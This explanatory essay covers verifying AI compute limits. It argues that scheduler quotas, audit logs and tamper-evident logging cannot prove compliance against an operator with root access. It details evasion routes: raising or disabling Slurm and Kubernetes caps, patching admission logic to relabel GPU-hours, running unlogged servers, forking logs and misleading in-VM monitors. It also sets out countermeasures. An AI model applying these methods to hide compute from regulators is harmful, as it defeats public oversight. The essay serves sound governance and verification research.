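# Why data-center software controls give no guarantee against the operator who runs them

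## Who sets a compute limit, who is bound by it and who runs the machines

A compute limit caps how much calculation an organisation may put into an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations. Training a large model, which means adjusting it on data until it performs well, takes thousands of specialised chips months. The number of operations is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it because there is no clear way to distinguish dangerous AI development from safe development, but very large training runs currently seem to be associated with danger.

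The simplest compute limit would ban training runs above 10^26 operations. The figure comes from US Executive Order 14110 of 2023. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the order temporarily required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The order banned no training runs, but stricter rules have been proposed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to pause the most advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, gives its threshold as 10^25 operations.

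*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours, if the chips achieve 34% of their peak speed. A firm that owns 100,000 of these chips has 216 million chip-hours in the same 90 days, so it could carry out the forbidden run and still have 86 million left for ordinary business.

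A compute limit involves three roles. The governed party is the organisation the limit applies to, here the imaginary firm. The operator administers the machines, their software and their records. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a treaty partner, wants to know whether the firm kept to the limit. Researchers often use only two roles. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security, and Kimpson and colleagues define the prover as the monitored operator. That definition suits a firm with its own data centers, but if the firm rents its computing, the definition treats the firm and the operator as one party even though they may want different things.

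The governed party may run the machines itself, as Google does in the data centers it builds for its own AI products, or it may be the customer of an outside company that runs them. An outside company helps the verifier most when it is neutral, meaning that it gains nothing from a breach, but many are not. In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's financial ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, and warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" wherever provider and developer are one firm or close partners. Governments nevertheless already rely on outside operators. A US rule of November 2026, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes, makes chip supplies to data centers abroad depend on how much computing those centers rent to Chinese companies.

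### The layers of a data center

A training job depends on layers of equipment and software. The table lists these layers from the bottom up and shows who can normally change each one under the two arrangements.

| Layer | What it does | The firm runs its own machines | The firm rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Houses, feeds and cools the servers | The firm, within what the grid supplies | The outside company |
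| Chips and firmware | Chips do the arithmetic; firmware is the built-in code that starts them | The manufacturer designs the chip and signs its firmware; the firm installs and configures it | The same, with the outside company installing and configuring |
| Management controller | Lets staff restart and reinstall a server from a distance | The firm | The outside company |
| Hypervisor | Divides a server into virtual machines and determines what each can see | The firm | The outside company |
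| Operating system | Runs programs and controls access to files | The firm | Usually the customer, inside its virtual machine |
| Scheduler | Assigns jobs to machines and can refuse a job that exceeds a quota | The firm | The outside company hands out servers; the customer often schedules its own jobs on them |
| Logs | Record what ran, where and for how long | The firm | Each side, for the layers it administers |

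The manufacturer has some control over the second layer, but it is limited. Baker and colleagues explain that secure boot, a common chip feature, lets a device start only with approved firmware, and that the hardware vendor typically approves it. The first start-up code is often stored in read-only memory at the factory and can't be altered electronically. But hardware often comes with an option to turn secure boot off, and even when it is on, the operator still decides what runs above the firmware. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the operator controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states.

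A server's management controller is a small computer on the main board. It has its own processor and network connection, and it keeps working while the server is off. Whoever holds its password can typically restart the server from a different disk and replace the operating system and everything that runs on it. Even a carefully locked-down operating system therefore still depends on that password.

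Even a well-audited hypervisor offers no protection against the person who maintains it. Baker and colleagues interviewed a security expert who thought that a small open-source hypervisor, after extensive auditing, would be fit even for high-stakes use. That may well be right about the code, but an audit establishes only that a program does its job, not that a given machine is running it. The administrator who installed the audited version can replace it with another. Hypervisors are usually meant to protect tenants from one another, which they do well.

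A company that rents servers, unlike one that runs its own, does not control the lower layers of the system. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper about confidential virtual machines, assumes that the provider controls the physical servers, the hypervisor and the network, and that tenants can see little of how the data center is run. A customer with root (full administrative authority) inside its virtual machine can falsify its own job records, but this does not change the provider's count of how many servers it rented and for how long.

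### The argument and its weak premise

Suppose the imaginary firm runs its own machines and assures a regulator that no training run crossed the line. It shows the scheduler's quota and 90 days of logs. The case against treating this as proof goes as follows:

1. Code, settings and records enforce the limit, and the same things serve to show that it held.
2. The operator has root and can rewrite all three.
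3. Everything else that bears on the question also lies within the operator's reach.

A compliance report based on the code, settings and records is therefore the operator's own word. It may be true, but an honest firm and a competent cheat would submit the same report, so the regulator can't use it to tell them apart.

The firm could cheat in several ways, which take different amounts of work. It could relabel the forbidden run in the logs as customer service. It could take servers out of the scheduler's inventory and use them as unlogged nodes, which appear in no record the regulator sees. Or it could train in a building the regulator doesn't know about, in which case the declared site's software could report accurately and still miss the breach. Baker and colleagues treat false declarations, undeclared use of known clusters and undeclared clusters as separate things to verify, and point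 out that a rational cheat will choose whichever is least likely to be caught. A firm that rents computing from outside companies could also split one training run among several providers or accounts, so that each handles only a part below the threshold, as Heim and colleagues discuss.

One proposed answer is compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the parties show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart give this method a central place. For the imaginary firm, the register would have to account for more than 86 million of the 216 million chip-hours, since fewer than 130 million must remain unexplained. A more efficient secret run would need fewer chip-hours, so a careful verifier would want more of them accounted for. The hard part is establishing that the entries are true, and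 if they come from the scheduler's own log, the argument above applies to all of them.

The third premise is the one that can fail. A chip may hold a signing key that the administrator cannot read. Such a key is the basis of attestation, a signed statement of which device is answering and what software it has loaded. A verifier may have a meter on the power feed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device that both sides can trust or monitor on every link between the data center and the outside world. Employees also remember things, and root access does not let anyone change their memories. In the rented arrangement, the customer also cannot alter the outside company's records. The regulator can then trust that company's word roughly to the extent that the company is neutral.

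An operator may be able to tamper with usage counters and on-chip clocks even though they are built into the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues object that these readings come from silicon the operator controls, and that trusting them would require tamper-resistant ways of reading them and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet. Whether a verifier can trust a piece of information depends more on who could change it after it leaves the chip than on whether it comes from hardware.

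The first premise also fails when something other than software limits compute. A firm with only 20,000 H100s would need about 270 days for the run, whatever its quota file contains. Scher and Thiergart favor a related idea, which is to group the chips in sets of, say, 128 and link the sets with low-bandwidth connections that can carry the text a finished model produces but not the traffic of a large training run. Anyone who can enter the hall can add a cable between sets, so the scheme needs physical monitoring. If the bandwidth cap is only a setting on a network switch, the second premise applies again.

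### How determined the operator is

Whether this matters in practice depends on who wants to get round the limit. For controls built into chips, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and says that they need different defences (CNAS, 2024). For controls that the operator itself administers, it helps to rank adversaries by how many people are involved in the breach.

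A careless operator might accidentally exceed a compute limit by losing count of how much it has used. A scheduler quota is close to ideal for preventing this, because it stops the job without anyone having to notice the total.

A single rogue administrator is harder to control, but the firm can still do it by dividing authority so that the person who edits the scheduler's settings cannot delete the copy of the log that another team keeps. This works because the firm and the regulator both want the limit enforced.

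Dividing authority between two teams guards against a rogue administrator, but it loses most of its value once management acts together, since both teams answer to the same people. The remaining check inside the firm is staff who refuse to take part or disclose what is happening. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, with an effectiveness that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Collusion by management is the threat that matters most when a firm runs its own machines, because training past the limit would take tens of thousands of chips for months and could hardly be one employee's private project.

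A state can also order a cloud company to cooperate, pressure a chip supplier or suppress a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues plan for chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all colluding against the verifier, so even a formerly neutral operator can no longer be treated as neutral. Many of the security experts they interviewed said they don't usually design for this situation. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evasion.

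### Guarantee, evidence and deterrence

A control can prevent a breach, help someone detect it, or deter it by making it not worth the risk. A guarantee is assurance that holds even if the operator tries to break the limit. It needn't make a breach impossible. Scher and Thiergart's standard for treaties is that a violation should require orders of magnitude more resources, for instance because a forbidden training run would take more than 100 times as long. A quota that the governed party can lift by editing a file makes a breach barely harder. "No guarantee" means only that software controls lack this assurance against a determined operator. Their weaker benefits have to be judged case by case.

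How much clean logs should lower a regulator's suspicion depends on how often cheating firms make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that the firm broke the limit, and that an honest firm always produces clean logs. If a cheating firm would always produce them too, clean logs leave the suspicion at 10%. If half of all cheating firms would make a mistake that shows in the logs, clean logs lower it to about 5%. That reduction comes entirely from the mistakes, so it disappears if the firm is skilled enough to avoid them.

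Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. A firm that weighs only what it could gain or lose will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds its expected gain. With prison terms as long as those in the Sanders-Casar bill, a modest chance of detection might deter the people who would have to give the orders, even if it doesn't deter their shareholders. Software records can raise that chance even if they can be forged, because forging them consistently for 90 days takes work and usually several people, any of whom may later talk.

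## A compute cap on a Slurm or Kubernetes cluster

In many data centers, the quota that the imaginary firm showed its regulator would be an entry in Slurm or Kubernetes. Slurm is a scheduler that universities and AI developers use for large training runs. Kubernetes does similar work for software packed into containers, and companies use it to train models and serve them to customers. Both are open source, so an outsider can read how a cap works, and whoever runs the cluster can change it.

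### How Slurm counts GPU time

Slurm has a central controller, a small program on every server and an optional database, according to the *Overview* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. The controller keeps the queue and decides which servers run which job. The program on each server runs the jobs it receives and reports back, and the database stores the accounting records. The controller reads its list of servers from a configuration file. SchedMD's sample file lists 9,999 machines using just a few ranges of server names. Slurm sends no jobs to a server missing from the list and records nothing about it.

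Users can't bypass the controller by sending work directly to a server. The controller issues a signed credential for each job step, which shows that the step may run on that server. But the signing key is stored on the operator's own machines, so the credential doesn't restrict the administrator.

A compute cap would use Slurm's limit on accumulated GPU-minutes. One GPU-minute is one GPU (graphics processing unit, such as the H100) reserved for one minute. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the limit covers all past, present and future jobs of a group of users. Once the group reaches it, Slurm kills the group's running GPU jobs and starts no new ones. Slurm can also limit each job separately, but this would not cap the total, because a long training run usually consists of many jobs, each continuing from a saved copy of the model. Either way, Slurm counts the time reserved under an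 account name, and counts it the same whether the job trained a model or answered customers' questions.

Slurm doesn't enforce the cap until an administrator changes one setting. ManKier's *slurm.conf*, an online copy of the manual page for Slurm's configuration file, lists another value of that setting that stops Slurm from accounting for any jobs. Slurm also gradually reduces the weight of past usage. The administrator chooses a half-life, after which an hour of old usage counts as half an hour. This is sensible for sharing a cluster fairly between research groups but a poor fit for a permanent cap. The administrator can exempt a class of jobs from this reduction, but can also have Slurm reset the counter at regular intervals.

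Some gaps come from the design of the limits. If the administrator limits one named GPU model and a user asks for "a GPU" without naming the model, the limit doesn't apply. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and suggests a small script that rejects such requests. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* describes the standard way to add such scripts to Slurm. The site writes the code, and the controller runs it on every submitted job, which the code can log, alter or reject. If someone deletes or breaks the script while the controller is running, the controller keeps using the last working version, so an accidental deletion or error doesn't disable the check. These scripts, the limits and the settings that enforce them make up the cluster's admission logic, which accepts or refuses a job before it starts.

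Three ranks of staff can change limits in Slurm. Coordinators, who usually manage one account, can adjust the limits of its users but can't raise them above the limit of the account's parent, according to SchedMD's *User Permissions*. Operators (here a Slurm rank, a narrower sense than the one used so far) can change any entry in the database and appoint other operators. Administrators can do all of that and also alter anything on the controller as if they had root access. New limits take effect immediately.

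### How Kubernetes admits a workload

Every ordinary request to a Kubernetes cluster goes to one central program, the API server. It belongs to the control plane, the software that decides what runs where. The Kubernetes documentation describes the path of a request as follows:

1. Authentication establishes who sent the request.
2. Authorisation establishes whether that person may take this kind of action. If the administrator has configured several authorisation modules, approval by any one of them is enough.
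3. Admission modules look at the contents of the request and can alter or reject it. A single rejection stops the request.
4. The API server writes the accepted request to a data store.

Other parts of the control plane then pick a server, and an agent on that server starts the work. The administrator configures which modules run.

The cap is one of the admission modules. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains how an administrator can limit the number of GPUs requested in a namespace (a named division of the cluster that usually belongs to one team). The API server refuses any request that would take the team over its quota. But the quota limits how many GPUs a team requests at one time, not its total GPU-hours, so a team with a quota of 1,000 GPUs may use them for a week or for three years. To limit the total, an administrator has to add software that watches usage and adjusts the quota.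 The same page advises administrators to restrict who may edit or delete a quota, to "make sure the enforcement stays enforced", but the administrators decide whether to follow that advice.

Kubernetes can also keep an audit log of who requested what and when. The API server creates the records, and a policy file determines which ones it keeps. Kubernetes' *Auditing* says that the server logs nothing without a policy file. Even with one, it logs only requests that match a rule, because the default level is "None", according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*. The administrator can store the records on a local disk or send them to an outside service as they are created.

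If the verifier ran that outside service, the administrator could not withdraw a record once it had arrived, which would be a real improvement over a local file. But the administrator would still write the policy that selects the records. In the default mode for outside services, Kubernetes also drops events that come in faster than it can send them, so a gap in the verifier's copy might have an innocent cause. The verifier should insist on a stricter mode, in which the API server refuses any request it fails to log on arrival.

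Some work never passes through the API server. The agent on each server can start programs by itself. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) describes this mainly as a way to start the control plane, which can't schedule itself before it is running. The agent normally reports each program to the API server, which displays a "mirror" copy but can't control the original. Kubernetes also warns that people with direct access to the servers or the data store can bypass both admission control and the audit log. The warning is about intruders, but an operator already has this access.

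### A cap of 6 million GPU-hours

Suppose the firm has a cluster of 4,096 H100s and the law forbids training runs above 10^25 operations, the threshold reported for the Sanders-Casar bill. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university's page on its own cluster, notes that the speed is half as high without sparsity, which gives 989 trillion. The example assumes that training reaches 40% of this peak.

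- Speed of the cluster: 4,096 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.62 × 10^18 operations per second
- Time to the legal threshold: 10^25 ÷ (1.62 × 10^18) ≈ 6.2 million seconds, or about 71 days
- GPU time: 4,096 GPUs × 71.4 days × 24 hours ≈ 7.0 million GPU-hours

The firm promises to stay below the threshold and caps its research account at 6 million GPU-hours, which Slurm would store as 360 million GPU-minutes. At the assumed speed, this is enough for about 8.5 × 10^24 operations. The cluster can supply 8.8 million GPU-hours over 90 days, and the firm uses the other 2.8 million to serve its customers. A Kubernetes quota could only approximate this cap, by limiting the research team to 2,777 GPUs at a time for the 90 days.

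The cap has weaknesses even if nobody cheats. It limits GPU-hours, while the law limits operations, and the number of operations per GPU-hour can change. If the firm's engineers raised utilisation from 40% to 47%, the forbidden run would fit within the cap of 6 million GPU-hours. NVIDIA also rates the chip as twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16, so an FP8 run at 40% utilisation would need only 3.5 million. A careful regulator would ask for a cap below 3.5 million, but the example keeps 6 million and BF16 for simplicity.

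The fading of past usage could disable the cap altogether. Say the half-life is 14 days. A full cluster uses 98,304 GPU-hours a day, and as new usage comes in and old usage fades, the counter approaches a ceiling:

daily usage × half-life ÷ ln 2 = 98,304 × 14 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 2.0 million GPU-hours

The counter would never get near 6 million, however long the run lasted. The cap could stop something only if the half-life were longer than about 42 days. An honest firm could easily make this mistake, and an inspector who looked up the limit in the database would still find the right number. In the rest of this example, the firm has exempted the account from fading.

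### Reconfiguration

The easiest way to break the cap is to change a setting. Anyone with Slurm's operator rank can raise the limit, and anyone with its administrator rank can turn enforcement off. Less obviously, Slurm also lets sites weight classes of jobs, so an hour can count double in one class, half in another, and not at all in a class with a weight of zero. A coordinator can't raise the cap but can move jobs between the accounts they manage. In Kubernetes, anyone with permission to edit the quota can raise it. The staff who hold these permissions make such changes as part of their normal work, because clusters often need their limits adjusted.

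A competent audit would probably catch an operator who only changed the limit. The operator can restore the old limit after the run, but the accounting database normally keeps each job's start time, end time and number of GPUs. An inspector who calculates usage from these records instead of trusting the counter would find 7.0 million GPU-hours, where the cap allowed 6 million. To hide the excess, the operator must also change the job records, which requires write access to the database, or switch accounting off and explain the gap in the records.

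Outsiders with no access to those records have very little evidence of whether a forbidden run took place. The firm bought the same chips either way, and a forbidden run need not draw more power than a permitted one. A verifier has more evidence if it received copies of the settings and job records during the run and can compare them with what the firm shows later. Cryptographic protection of logs strengthens this comparison by exposing later edits, but it doesn't ensure that entries were accurate when written.

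### Patched admission logic

An operator can also leave the cap in place and change the program that applies it. This requires root access on the machine that runs the controller or the API server, or at least permission to install software there. The altered program exempts one group of jobs and treats all others as before. The database still shows a limit of 360 million GPU-minutes, and the configuration file still has enforcement switched on. If the inspector submits a test job that exceeds the limit, the controller rejects it.

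The job records may not reveal the run either, because the same controller produces them. The altered program could record 6.0 million hours of the run as research and the remaining 1.0 million as customer service. The inspector would then find 6.0 million hours of research and 2.8 million of customer service, exactly as the firm promised, and the total would match the cluster's capacity.

Comparing the installed program with the published version is of limited help. Slurm is open source, so an inspector could in principle check a fingerprint of the installed files against the official release. But differences from the release are normal, because SchedMD invites sites to write their own submission code and describes replacing one of the supplied plugins as the simplest way to build a new one in C. The inspector would have to read the site's own code, judge whether each exception is legitimate,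 and then establish that the code loaded in the machine's memory is the code they read.

The best outside evidence probably comes from the firm's customers. If the records attribute 2.8 million GPU-hours to customer service, customers should have received and paid for that much service, and their invoices are not on the controller. The comparison is rough because serving costs vary and a firm can waste capacity, so it might well miss a discrepancy of 1.0 million hours. The other source is the firm's engineers, since one of them wrote the exception and, in most firms, another reviewed it or at least wondered about it.

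### Unlogged nodes

The firm could also leave Slurm unchanged. Suppose it owns another 1,024 H100s, in 128 servers of eight, and never enters them in the inventory. Staff run them by hand or with a second scheduler that the regulator doesn't know about. This requires no permissions in Slurm or Kubernetes, only control over the servers, which means people who can buy, install and connect them.

In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, these servers do

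1,024 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 operations.

That is less than a third of the legal threshold, which the hidden servers would need about 286 days to reach on their own. They matter because the firm can add their work to a run on the declared cluster that stays just under the cap.

| Over 90 days | Records shown to the regulator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4,096 | 5,120 |
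| GPU-hours available | 8.8 million | 11.1 million |
| GPU-hours spent on training | 6.0 million | 8.2 million |
| Operations in the run | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 |

The records in the middle column all agree, and none is forged. The controller's inventory matches the database, the job times add up to the GPU-minute counter, and the counter stands at the cap. An inspector could pick any job at random and verify it to the minute, because the records describe the declared servers correctly. The only false claim is that there are no other servers, and Slurm cannot test it. Compute accounting fails here for the same reason, since it covers only the hours of the chips on the list.

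Kubernetes has a milder version of the problem. The agent on a server can start work by itself, so some of the work may be missing from the records even though the machine is on the inventory.

Unlogged nodes leave the least evidence in software but the most outside it. The chip supplier, or at least a reseller, knows that it sold 5,120 GPUs. At full load the extra chips alone draw about 0.7 megawatts, which an electricity meter records. A visitor can count the servers. More people also have to take part, because one administrator can't bring in 128 servers without purchasing and facilities staff noticing. This is a reason for a regulator with a limited budget to spend less time reading job logs and more time finding out how many chips the firm has.

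### Asking the cluster to check itself

A checker that fingerprints the scheduler's files every hour and reports any change works reasonably well against a user who has broken in and patched the software, but not against the operator. The checker runs on the operator's machine and depends on the operating system to read the files. Someone with root can therefore control what the regulator is told, either by altering the checker or by altering the operating system so that it gives the checker a clean copy of a file while the controller runs a different one.

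Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that a program can have a secret way in that doesn't appear in its source code. He described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both changes into each new version of itself. He could then delete both changes from the compiler's source code, and new copies of the login program would still have the secret way in, even though the source of both programs showed nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't make a program trustworthy if you don't also trust the people who supplied the tools that built it.

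Publishing the scheduler's source code doesn't prove that the cluster enforces a compute cap. "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, showed that a compiler can insert code that appears nowhere in the source of the program it compiles. The firm could therefore show the regulator honest source code for Slurm, compile it in front of an inspector with a compiler the firm supplied, and still produce a program that ignores the cap. An operator would hardly need this method, since replacing the finished program is much easier. The lecture is more useful for showing that another inspection of the source code wouldn't prove what the cluster runs.

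A monitor inside a virtual machine has the same weakness. Suppose the regulator writes its own monitoring program, and the firm agrees to run it unmodified in a virtual machine on every declared server. The program counts GPUs, reads the clock and measures the load through virtual hardware presented by the hypervisor, which the operator configures. On a server with eight GPUs, the operator can assign four to the monitor's virtual machine and four to another. Even a bug-free monitor would then report four GPUs to the regulator instead of eight.

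Moving the monitor to a lower layer helps only if the operator doesn't control that layer too. An inspector who starts a server from her own disk no longer depends on the installed operating system or hypervisor. She still depends on the firmware and the management controller, and she learns only about that server on that day. Her inspection is still much stronger evidence than a self-report, mostly because the operator can't be sure which server she will pick.

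### What the cap is good for

The cap is still useful to the firm. A researcher without special rights can't lift the limit, install software on the controller or send jobs to a server without a credential. She would have to find a security flaw or a mistake in the settings. Most people who use a cluster are in her position, and few of them want to break the law. They are more likely to misjudge the length of a run, or to leave behind a script that resubmits a failed job all weekend. Slurm stops that automatically when the counter reaches the limit. The firm can also choose a setting that starts a job only if enough GPU-minutes remain to finish it, which avoids killing a run halfway.

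The setting makes it harder to cut compute use quickly in an emergency. According to SchedMD, when it is on, Slurm won't kill a running job for exceeding its limit, even if someone has lowered the limit since the job started. Changing a quota in Kubernetes doesn't affect running work either. If a regulator ordered the firm to halve its cap overnight, the new cap would be in the database at once, but the current job could run for weeks unless someone cancelled it by hand.

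The usual remedy against a lone administrator is to divide authority between teams, which security specialists call separation of duties. On a Slurm cluster, one team might set the limits, another install software on the controller, and a third keep the copies of the job records. With two-person approval, a second employee must also agree to any change to the cap or the admission logic before it takes effect. An administrator who wants to run a private project on the firm's GPUs would then need an accomplice, and would have to reveal the plan in order to recruit one.

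Slurm's own ranks are not enough to enforce two-person approval, since one person with the operator or administrator rank can lift the cap. Authority therefore also has to be divided outside Slurm, in the rules for who may log in to the controller, who may install software on it and who may delete records. If the same engineer can get root on the controller and on the machine that stores the approvals, two-person approval works only as long as that engineer chooses to follow it.

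Management can get around separation of duties without overruling anyone. The second approver may accept in good faith a request to exempt a group of jobs "for a customer benchmark", or both employees may know the real purpose and comply. Either way, the regulator sees a properly approved change.

A regulator might still want to require that every change to the cap involve two people from different teams and that a third team hold the records, because this would help establish responsibility after a breach is discovered. If any administrator can lift the cap alone, management can blame a breach on a single employee, and the regulator may find this hard to disprove. With the requirement in place, that explanation is hard to sustain for a run that occupied thousands of GPUs for more than two months.

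## Tamper-evident logs kept by the party being checked

Once a forbidden run is over, the firm might try to hide it by editing the job records. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, even though the firm writes the records, stores them and has root on every machine involved. The simplest method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. The logging software calculates a new fingerprint after each entry, using the entry and the previous fingerprint:

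- fingerprint 1 = hash(entry 1)
- fingerprint 2 = hash(fingerprint 1, entry 2)
- fingerprint 3 = hash(fingerprint 2, entry 3)

Anyone who changes entry 2 therefore changes every fingerprint from the second onwards.

Chaining log entries by fingerprint does not by itself stop the operator, who can edit an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. It becomes useful when the operator gives the regulator the latest fingerprint during the run, which commits the operator to everything written so far. Suppose the regulator receives a fingerprint on day 30, and on day 80 the operator relabels a job from day 20. The operator can still produce a log that looks consistent, but its fingerprint for day 30 won't match the regulator's copy. The operator can still edit anything written since the last commitment, so hourly commitments are much better than monthly ones.

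### Keys that the machine erases

Some machines can't report every hour. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a scheme for machines that contact a trusted computer only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank terminal. They wanted to stop an intruder from taking over the machine and rewriting its log to hide the break-in. The scheme works as follows:

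1. The machine and the trusted computer share a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new fingerprint. Nobody can calculate this code without the key.
3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.
4. The trusted computer later derives all the keys from the starting key and checks the codes.

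An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. A hash can't be run backwards, so he can't recover the earlier keys or forge a code for an altered entry. This property is called forward security. He can delete the log, but the trusted computer will detect that it is missing. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can't overwrite anything, such as a write-once disk or a printer.

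The scheme doesn't help if the operator was dishonest from the start. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. An operator with root access has control from the first entry, so none of the log is protected.

The operator can even rewrite old entries. The scheme depends on the machine erasing each key, but someone with root can copy the starting key before the first entry. From that key they can derive all the others and write a new 90-day log in which every code is valid. In a mailing-list post, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes Kelsey's own warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

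If the regulator takes the firm to court, the firm can also claim that the regulator forged the log, because both hold the starting key. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) criticise such shared-key schemes because the public can't verify the logs. Digital signatures solve this problem, since only the firm can sign its commitments but anyone can check the signatures.

### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

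Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy from the start. Their design relies on outside auditors, who collect the operator's signed commitments and check them against each other. This checking is slow with a hash chain, because an auditor needs every fingerprint between an old entry and the latest commitment to connect the two. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the evidence for one randomly chosen event at about 800 megabytes with a hash chain and 3 kilobytes with their method.

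The method uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes each log entry to produce a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until one fingerprint, the root, is left. The operator signs the root and hands it out as the commitment.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The proof for C consists of D's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's fingerprint, combines that with the fingerprint of A and B, and compares the outcome with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

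A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries at the end. Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log contained only A, B and C, and the operator has since added D. The operator sends the fingerprints of C and D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the combined fingerprint and C's, and the new root from all three. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a formula for the proof's size in a nearly identical tree. By that formula, the proof for the log of 1,048,576 entries takes at most 21 fingerprints. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers.

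Keeping a tamper-evident log takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core. But if the operator knows that nobody will ever examine a commitment, it can tamper undetected with the entries that commitment covers. Random checks are enough to catch an operator who tampers regularly.

Auditors often want to confirm that they have seen every entry of a certain kind, which an ordinary Merkle tree doesn't let them do. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that each branch also carries a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest bank transaction. The summary could also be a sum of GPU-hours. A regulator could then read the research account's total at the root and check the addition by opening a few random branches, without seeing every job. Compute accounting would take less work and be less intrusive.

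### Different logs for different readers

An operator can also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a foreign treaty partner. Each log passes every inclusion and consistency check, so neither reader notices anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view could defeat the auditing in Certificate Transparency, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a remedy.

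Readers can detect a forked log by comparing their commitments. If two readers hold different signed roots for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove misconduct. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft internet standard for logs of users' encryption keys, describes such a fork as permanent and easily detectable. No consistency proof can rejoin the two versions, so to hide the fork the operator has to keep the two readers from comparing roots for as long as both logs exist.

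Outside witnesses can compare roots on behalf of all readers. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the roots it signed before. One honest witness is enough to show that the operator has only added entries. To guard against a split view, readers can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses. If ten of 15 witnesses must sign, any two groups of ten share at least five members, so the operator could get two conflicting roots approved only if at least five witnesses cheated.

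It matters who runs the witnesses. Transparency.dev, which promotes these logs, reports that custodians around the world hold 15 witness devices, but one team is responsible for the whole network, and the project wants more independent organisations to join. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a related scheme in which machines write each other's latest fingerprints into their own logs, so that rewriting one log means rewriting the others. That would help if the machines belonged to rival companies, but a single firm with root access to all of them can rewrite all the logs together.

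Witnesses can compare only what the operator shows them. If a firm keeps an accurate private record of the forbidden run but never sends anyone a commitment to it, there is no split view for the witnesses to detect.

### Replaying a program on a trusted copy

A monitor inside a virtual machine depends on what the operator's hypervisor shows it. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, found a way to check a program on someone else's computer without trusting the hypervisor or the hardware. In their example, Alice relies on Bob's computer to run a program, and both have a copy of the virtual machine that contains it. The check works like this:

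1. Bob's hypervisor logs every message the virtual machine sends or receives. It also logs anything else that a replay couldn't predict, such as a key press or the exact moment of a hardware interrupt.
2. Bob's computer attaches a signed commitment to its log to every outgoing message. Alice signs her messages too, and each side acknowledges what it receives.
3. Alice later asks for the log and checks it against the commitments she has collected.
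4. She starts her own copy of the virtual machine, feeds it the recorded inputs at the same points, and checks that it sends the same messages.

If Bob changed the program in a way that affected its messages, the replay won't reproduce them. If he rewrites the log afterwards, it won't match the commitments. Even if he also tampered with the hypervisor, no log can make the correct program produce messages it could never have sent. Alice can also hand the evidence to a third party, who can repeat the check without trusting either of them.

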